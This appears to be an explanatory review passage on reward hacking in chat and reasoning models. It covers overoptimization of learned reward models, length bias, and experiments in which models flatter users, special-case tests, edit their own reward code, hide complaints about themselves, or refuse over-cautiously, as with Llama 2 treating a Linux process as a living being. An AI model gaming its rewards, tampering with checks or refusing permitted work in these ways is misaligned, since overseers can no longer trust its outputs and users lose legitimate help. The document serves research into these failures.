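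The starting points are a second confound. A clean test would compare each preference-trained chat model with the same model after only outcome-based training was added. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and the developers of OLMo have described their training in varying detail, and no pair of their models clearly allows this comparison.

| Pair | Had the earlier model had preference training? | Was it the partner's actual starting point? |
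|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Yes, but DeepSeek also rewarded it for passing automatic checks | No, R1 started from V3's base model |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B | Yes, if the researchers used the chat version | Not if they used the chat version, since Alibaba lists the base model as the start |
| Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2 | Unclear, as Mistral has published little about it | Probably, at least for the first version of Magistral |
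| OLMo 3 32B Think-SFT and Think | No, it had only imitated examples | Yes, but preference training came in between |

The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, 32%. Its earlier model was trained on answers written by R1 and QwQ, so it may have picked up some of their behavior before reinforcement learning began. The later model then went through both preference training and outcome-based training, so the increase can't be credited to either alone. Some of the reasoning models in the four pairs were also trained partly with learned reward models. The results support the claim that modern reasoning training as a whole raises the rate of gaming, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing human judges with automatic checks.

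It is also unclear whether reasoning itself makes models cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much newer models could reason before acting. Every model they tested gamed its objective more at high effort than at low effort, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with low or high effort. What a model learned during training seems to matter more than how long it reasons about a task.

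### From small gaming to classic exploits

If chat models had a learned reluctance to cheat, training that rewards mild cheating might weaken it. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained Anthropic models on a sequence of tasks that began with political flattery and moved on to more serious gaming, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then used a new task that let the models edit the code that calculated their reward. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, without any training on that exploit, while a model that had not gone through the sequence never did.

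Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT. They first tuned it to be purely helpful and to reason in a hidden scratchpad. They then repeatedly used best-of-n sampling, generating five answers per prompt and tuning the model on the highest-scoring ones. They used four sets of questions that gave the highest scores to exploits already seen in real models, such as sycophancy.

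After 15 rounds, the model gamed its objective 2.6 times as often as before on four other sets of questions. The rate rose 19 percentage points on a task where the model chose between two programs, a good solution that failed a faulty test and a list of special cases that passed every test. It rose only one point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself. In its hidden reasoning, the model also thought more about what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated.

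These experiments are good evidence for the relocation view's claim that evaluator-pleasing and classic exploits are related. Rewarding a model for telling people what they want to hear made it more willing to accept a special-cased program. But the researchers deliberately trained on questions where gaming scored best. In ordinary preference training, the honest answer often gets the highest rating, and annotators may penalize obvious flattery. GPT-4o had extensive preference training, yet its exploit rate on Thaman's standard tasks was below 1%, so any such side effect of ordinary training was small there.

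The study of GPT-3.5 also provides direct evidence of limited ability. The researchers had built more sophisticated tasks, but the model didn't understand them, so they used easy multiple-choice questions instead. The absence of elaborate exploits in chat models of 2022 and 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what training had taught them. Limited ability is a much weaker explanation for GPT-4o and V3.

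Chat models could also discover exploits without any change to their parameters. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez (2024) had GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models reflect repeatedly on their earlier attempts at a task. This was enough to make the models game specifications, including in ways they might not on a first attempt. A typical chat user asks a question and reads one answer, so the model has no score to improve and no earlier attempts to learn from. The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini on examples generated through such reflection, and in very rare cases it then edited its own reward function.

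Restraint can also weaken during later training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning only to improve the model's abilities. As this training went on, the model reasoned more about how it would be rewarded. The researchers saw a similar increase when they gave more of this training to models that had already had safety training, though they didn't study it in depth. If this is typical, a chat model's good record is weak evidence of how a reasoning model built from it will behave.

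However, outcome-based training doesn't always produce exploits quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately flawed checkers. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family learned to exploit these checkers very slowly unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits. After tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used others more often with or without that instruction, while the Qwen models did so only with it. So an exploitable reward is not sufficient, at least within the amount of training that EleutherAI tried, and what a model has learned beforehand also makes a difference.

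### The missing experiment

The evidence so far suggests that chat models had learned real but limited restraint, which looked stronger than it was because they lacked opportunities to game their objectives. It doesn't show where the restraint came from. Human judges, short episodes, imitation of well-behaved examples and the absence of rewarded exploits could each have contributed, and chat models were trained under all four conditions at once.

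To separate these causes, researchers would need to train the same base model on the same exploitable tasks with two kinds of reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) makes a partial comparison. It trains models that reason before they answer and models that don't on the same deliberately hackable reward, and measures how many of their answers come to contain the word "absolutely". The reasoning models exploited the reward sooner, but both kinds ended up close to the maximum. This suggests that a lack of explicit reasoning delays gaming but doesn't prevent it. However, the paper didn't vary the reward, and the exploit needed no files or tools.

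The choice of starting model would matter. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, because they came from the last generation before outcome-based training became standard. A newer model might already have learned to exploit tests, or learned not to, and either could distort the result.

Copies of one such model could then train on the same programming tasks, with files they can edit and tests that have known flaws. Human judgments would determine the reward for some copies, and the flawed tests would determine it for the others. Within each group, some copies would get credit for one step at a time and others for the whole task, which makes four groups. All four should have about the same amount of training and KL divergence from the starting model. A hidden set of sound tests would measure the true quality of the programs.

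If exploits stayed rare wherever people judged the work, even over long tasks, human judgment would be the cause. If they stayed rare only with one-step rewards, the cause would be the short horizon. If all four groups exploited the tests about equally, chat models had probably just lacked the opportunity. If the human-judged models left the test files alone but wrote faulty programs that their judges approved, that would favour the relocation view.

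MONA has already compared the two horizons while keeping the kind of judge the same. Comparing kinds of judge would be more expensive, because people would have to inspect thousands of programs. The comparison would also have to vary how long raters get for each program, since a rater with two minutes effectively provides a different reward function from one with an hour.

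## Does raising a learned preference score make answers worse?

Raising a learned preference score usually makes answers better at first, but makes them worse past some point. The two views disagree about where that point is and whether the developers of chat models passed it. The 2020 summarization experiment found the decline using human judges, but measuring the whole curve of answer quality against score takes a great many human comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model.

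### The gold-model experiment

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the true reward. They called it the gold reward model. The experiment had three steps:

1. A chat model trained only by imitation wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons.
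2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
3. The researchers optimized the chat model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They also tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which is measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model. Two formulas fit the results well:

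Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial rise, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, and each method has its own values of α and β. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

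The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

This best-of-n example uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
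|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

In the experiment, the proxy score grew roughly linearly with d. If it were exactly proportional to d, it would rise by 50% from d = 2 to d = 3, even though the gold score had lost a quarter of its gain by d = 3.

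The peak is quite flat, so a developer who stops anywhere between n = 16 and n = 1,000 gets at least 90% of the possible gain. Even at d = 3, the answers are still better than the starting model's. Under the stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires true reward to fall, the step from d = 2 to d = 3 would count, but the optimization as a whole would not.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then gives an expected gain of

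gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimization never makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers, where a feature that used to indicate quality may no longer do so. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training on such a score rewards a chat model for apologizing even when nothing has gone wrong.

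Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically for both methods. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so the formula predicts a later and higher peak for a larger proxy. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same ones didn't help.

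The researchers compared chat models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between the proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both models. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models game a reward model more, but it comes from only two sizes.

### What the KL penalty can and can't do

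Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy score at any given KL divergence was higher but the gold score was no better, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty only made the model settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

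A limit on KL divergence also doesn't carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for both the rise and the decline, so four nats may be a lot for best-of-n and very little for reinforcement learning. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

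The penalty can also fail completely in a theoretical case. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned score as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

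Raising an answer's probability from a tiny p to a costs about a · log(a/p) nats. Suppose that training makes answers with an error of 1,000 points come up 1% of the time, which adds 10 points to the average score:

- If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, such answers start out with a probability of one in a billion. The cost is about 0.16 nats.
- If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the cost is about 5,000 nats.

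In the heavy-tailed case, the model can use a larger error to gain the same score with even less divergence. An error of a million points that occurs once in 100,000 answers also adds 10 points to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The average score can therefore rise arbitrarily high with almost no divergence from the starting model, while the answers are on average no better than that model's.

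Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value arbitrarily high if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But they believe that in practice the errors are not independent of the true value, and Gao and colleagues' falling curves suggest the same.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the observed declines. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score very highly. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The theorem is more a warning about future reward models, and a reason not to credit the KL penalty alone with the success of preference training.

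### Ensembles and training without a reward model

If each reward model makes different mistakes, combining several should make those mistakes harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up much like Gao and colleagues' but with open models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In one version, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

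For example, suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. B has a higher average than A (2.4 to 2) but a lower minimum (1 to 2), and the disagreement penalty also counts heavily against it.

With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the researchers saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest score from the ensemble of reward models or penalized disagreement among them. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

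In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods alone reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01) prevented it without making the final answers noticeably worse. With a single reward model, τ had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline. That penalty removed much of the benefit of training, so the final answers were considerably worse.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Five models trained on the same labels will share any mistake in those labels.

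The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied τ, which controls how strongly training keeps a model close to its starting version, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

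The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape probably doesn't mean much. The reward that these methods learn implicitly can be inaccurate for unfamiliar answers in the same way.

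### Measurements on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment to find out how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. With M between 600 and 300,000, the peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are constants. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons therefore adds about 11% less to the peak gain than going from 3,000 to 30,000.

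The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help a developer find anything much better than the best of that many draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. In this idealized model, the useful KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as much data moves the peak out by only about 2.3 nats. The fit remained good when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

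*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of new pairs of stories.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the chat model reached a higher peak Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, when it trained with a judge that gave only verdicts. By the end of training, the models had dropped from their peak by an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons.

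One of these models peaked at 803 points and ended at 501, below the 542 points of a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge. So a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how reliable it remains when a chat model is optimized against it. Larger chat models trained with a reasoning judge peaked earlier, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' result. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter model around step 320.

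But stronger optimization wasn't always harmful. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty strength τ between 0.1 and 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, the smallest value gave the highest gold score. Those runs apparently hadn't reached the point where weakening the penalty lowers that score.

The gold model's scores also didn't fully measure quality. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A different model compared stories from the two kinds of training and picked those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

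### Where released chat models stood on the curve

Supporters of the suppression view can accept these curves and still object that they show what could go wrong, not what happened to released chat models. The gold model is synthetic, and researchers deliberately keep optimizing past the peak. Developers can stop before that, collect new comparisons and ask people whether the answers have improved.

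The objection about synthetic judges is fairly weak, because the decline also occurs with human judges. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes experiments in which crowdworkers both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. The win rate again rose with the proxy score and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers, the decline disappeared, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse. If so, Gao and colleagues' perfectly consistent gold labels may have made overoptimization look milder than it would be with people.

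Early stopping is a much better defence. In the same experiments, the model trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons beat an OpenAI model 55% of the time, up from 44% before preference training. Moderate best-of-n sampling also seems fairly safe. *West-of-N* (2024), which used best-of-n to create training data for reward models, reports no reward hacking at n = 64.

Refreshing the data also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, should add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round. Because of the logarithm, the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second.

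*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models. After one round, heavy optimization pushed the gold score below that of the starting model. Later rounds avoided this collapse, especially when the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Starting the chat model afresh in each round also helped. Models that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

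Two developers published evidence on their own chat models during this period. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers split their preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a chat model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Anthropic also used one of the main remedies for this problem, updating its reward models and chat models about once a week.

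*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat model, describes five versions of preference training with new human comparisons. The developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They also checked the answers with a second reward model trained on different data, and had people evaluate the major versions. They report that they had "not yet observed" a divergence between score and human preference.

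The KL penalty probably did not keep answers from getting worse, because it was very weak, with τ at 0.005 for the largest model. Early stopping and new data are more plausible explanations.

Even so, Llama 2's own reward models rated it more favourably than outside judges did. They favoured it over ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still preferred the latest version of Llama 2 in more than 60% of cases. Human raters, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie, leaving 32.5% for ChatGPT. Reward models can overrate a model while its answers are still improving as well as after they start getting worse, so these figures don't show that Llama 2 had passed its peak.

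Lambert recalls users saying that several models in 2023 had "too much RLHF". He gives the example of Llama 2 refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process because it treated this as harm to a living being. Lambert warns against blaming the training method, even though this looks like overoptimization. The developers' guidelines for the data and the instructions the model received in use also determined how cautious it was.

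The clearest report of an actual decline at a large developer came slightly later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that the model gamed the reward model for helpfulness and did worse on complex reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models out of its large-scale reasoning training and added preference rewards only in the last stage. A developer could therefore run into this decline in practice, notice it and limit it.

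This evidence suggests that released chat models were usually near or before the point where human ratings would have peaked. The evidence is weak, because most developers published no such curves, and those who did had an interest in a good result. It also provides little information about faults that raters don't see. Gao and colleagues concede that their experiment leaves these out, because the gold model is right by definition, and a developer who uses human ratings to decide when to stop would miss them too.

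## Were the improved answers better or only longer?

Chat models usually write longer answers after preference training, and raters can easily mistake padding for quality. Some of the extra text is useful, so the dispute is about how much of the improvement would remain if the answers had stayed the same length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this question with small open models and three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the worse one came from a prompt asking for an unhelpful answer.

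### From a slight preference to a strong one

The comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the preferred choice 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Ordinary users' votes look similar. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring longer answers reproduces about 57% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

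Reward models exaggerate this preference. The WebGPT reward model predicted the annotators' choices only 61.5% of the time, but among several answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. The gap was large mainly for pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer answer. When the gap was large but the model had favoured the wrong answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. The model learned to favour length because it was an easy pattern to find in data that was otherwise hard to learn from.

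Optimization then amplifies the preference again. Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula translates this into a lead of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, for the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues set τ to 0.04. At the theoretical optimum, that lead multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by e^(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300. A model that started out giving both equally often would then give the longer one more than 99% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this, but it also shifts the model toward longer answers.

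The published examples show both padding and improvement. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave much the same reason, then added discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model answered paper and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly answered iron and aluminium nails and added a long explanation.

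### How much of the gain was length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and compared the reward scores within each group before and after training. Suppose training raises the score of short answers from 0 to 0.1 and of long answers from 1 to 1.1, and the model goes from giving only short answers to giving only long ones. Its average score rises by 1.1 points, but only 0.1 of that, or 9%, is improvement at a given length.

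They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer hits a target length, which is 120 to 250 tokens depending on the setting. Language models imitating human annotators then compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
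| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length accounted for all but 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, most of it on RLCD and slightly less than half on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share not due to length was then 15%.

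Surprisingly, rewarding a model only for length produced about the same win rates as using a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Even if the judges liked longer text, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its answers were longer but won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. Rewarding length can therefore improve answers somewhat, even though the reward doesn't measure whether they are right.

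These models had 7 billion parameters, and no people judged the final answers. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that in the 2020 summarization experiment, human judges' preference for the trained model's summaries also shrank after the researchers controlled for length.

Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, longer answers scored slightly lower, possibly because refusals are short and usually harmless. The chat model's answers did not get longer.

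### Removing the reward for length

Singhal and colleagues tried seven countermeasures. The table shows the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary preference training, where 50% means the two are equally good. A dash means training failed to raise the reward.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
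| Rescale the rewards during training | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtract a penalty for length | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Leave out very long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balance the comparisons by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add comparisons with answers to other questions | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Train the reward model only on pairs it found hard | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

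No method worked everywhere. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards shortened the answers by more than 40% and barely changed the win rate, so around 100 tokens per answer had made almost no difference to the judges. On Stack, balancing the comparisons produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and better than those from ordinary training. The Stack data evidently contained information about quality that the reward model had missed because it relied on length. But the reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.

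Later methods corrected the reward model more directly. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs whose sum had to predict people's choices. An extra training term made one output follow length as closely as possible and kept the other uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length output and trained chat models on the other. At any given length, these models scored higher than models trained on an ordinary reward model. A length penalty also helped, but less than this method did.

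Other researchers had less success with ODIN. Lamparth and colleagues describe two later comparisons in which ODIN did no better than ordinary training. But one compared answers of different lengths, and in the other the ODIN model was worse after training than before, so that training run may have failed.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a correction that needs no retraining. For each answer, it fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and subtracts the fitted value from the answer's score. If answers of a certain length typically score 2.5, one that scores 3 gets a corrected score of 0.5. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the correction raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by about 3 percentage points on a standard test in the original experiments.

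This correction assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, but it often does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which both data balancing and ODIN's approach more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

### Length in the rankings

Length also distorted the tests that developers used to compare chat models. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easy this test was to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its score rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

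Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a formula to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(a + b · tanh(ΔL/s) + c)

Here, a is the difference in strength between the models, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and c adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting ΔL to zero removes the effect of length. For example, if a and c are zero and b is 0.5, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer wins about 59% of comparisons, and setting ΔL to zero brings this back to 50%.

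After the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% with the same prompts. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Commercial models, which often gave shorter answers, generally moved up. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, since their developers may have optimized for the test.

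The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers. Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to favour longer answers, so it is not a neutral standard either. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a similar correction there in 2024, called style control. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, length was a dominant style factor in the votes, and controlling for it changed the rankings substantially.

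The changes in AlpacaEval's ranking suggest that length explains more of the apparent progress of open models than of the leading commercial ones. Padding was widespread, but it was probably not the main reason people preferred the best chat models. This evidence is indirect because the ranking compares finished models and doesn't show how much each one gained from preference training.

### Does gaming move when one outlet closes?

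Correcting one bias in a reward may lead the model to exploit other features correlated with that bias, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They expected a length penalty to affect confidence in particular. Hedging makes an answer longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models also tend to give higher scores to confident answers.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They trained it by reinforcement learning against a recent open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each penalty four times with different random seeds. The trained models then took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and answered trivia questions from TriviaQA in their own words while stating how confident they were. In a test of sycophancy, a user challenged the model's answers.

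| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Share of correct answers that became wrong after a challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice results stayed about as good. But the models got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Their confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether an answer was correct. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty.

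This supports the relocation view, but the fall in accuracy is better established than its cause. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so the penalty may also have made factual answers less accurate in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the change. They used one chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty is 0.29 to 0.52.

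The runs without a penalty support the suppression view equally well. Ordinary preference training made the answers slightly longer but left stated confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. Sycophancy did not change significantly at any penalty, although Lamparth and colleagues had reason to expect that it might. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers by eight models, they found that answers endorsing a user's questionable behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The serious damage in this experiment came from an attempted remedy, not from preference training itself.

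It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, so earlier training may partly explain why the model was confident and why it often gave in when challenged. The new training was also fairly short, at 600 steps.

Lamparth and colleagues cite two other possible cases of substitution. In an experiment by Miao and colleagues, three models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining gaming took the form of overcautious refusals. In the loan experiment from the MONA paper, a model that could no longer mention an applicant's nationality signalled it through tone.

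### What a fixed test set can't show

Researchers usually check a length correction on a fixed set of answers. It looks successful if the corrected scores no longer rise with length but are still higher for better answers. But further training changes which answers the chat model writes, and the outcome depends on how length relates to other features in those answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple example. In it, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. Four chat models then train on the corrected reward, differing only in how the three features are correlated in their answers.

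| In the chat model's answers | Result of removing the reward for length |
|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse, and length is unrelated to confidence | Quality improves and confidence stays the same |
| Longer answers are worse, and length is related to confidence | Quality improves, but confidence also shifts |
| Longer answers are better, and length is related to confidence | Quality falls and confidence shifts |
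| Longer answers are better, and length is unrelated to confidence | Quality falls and confidence stays the same |

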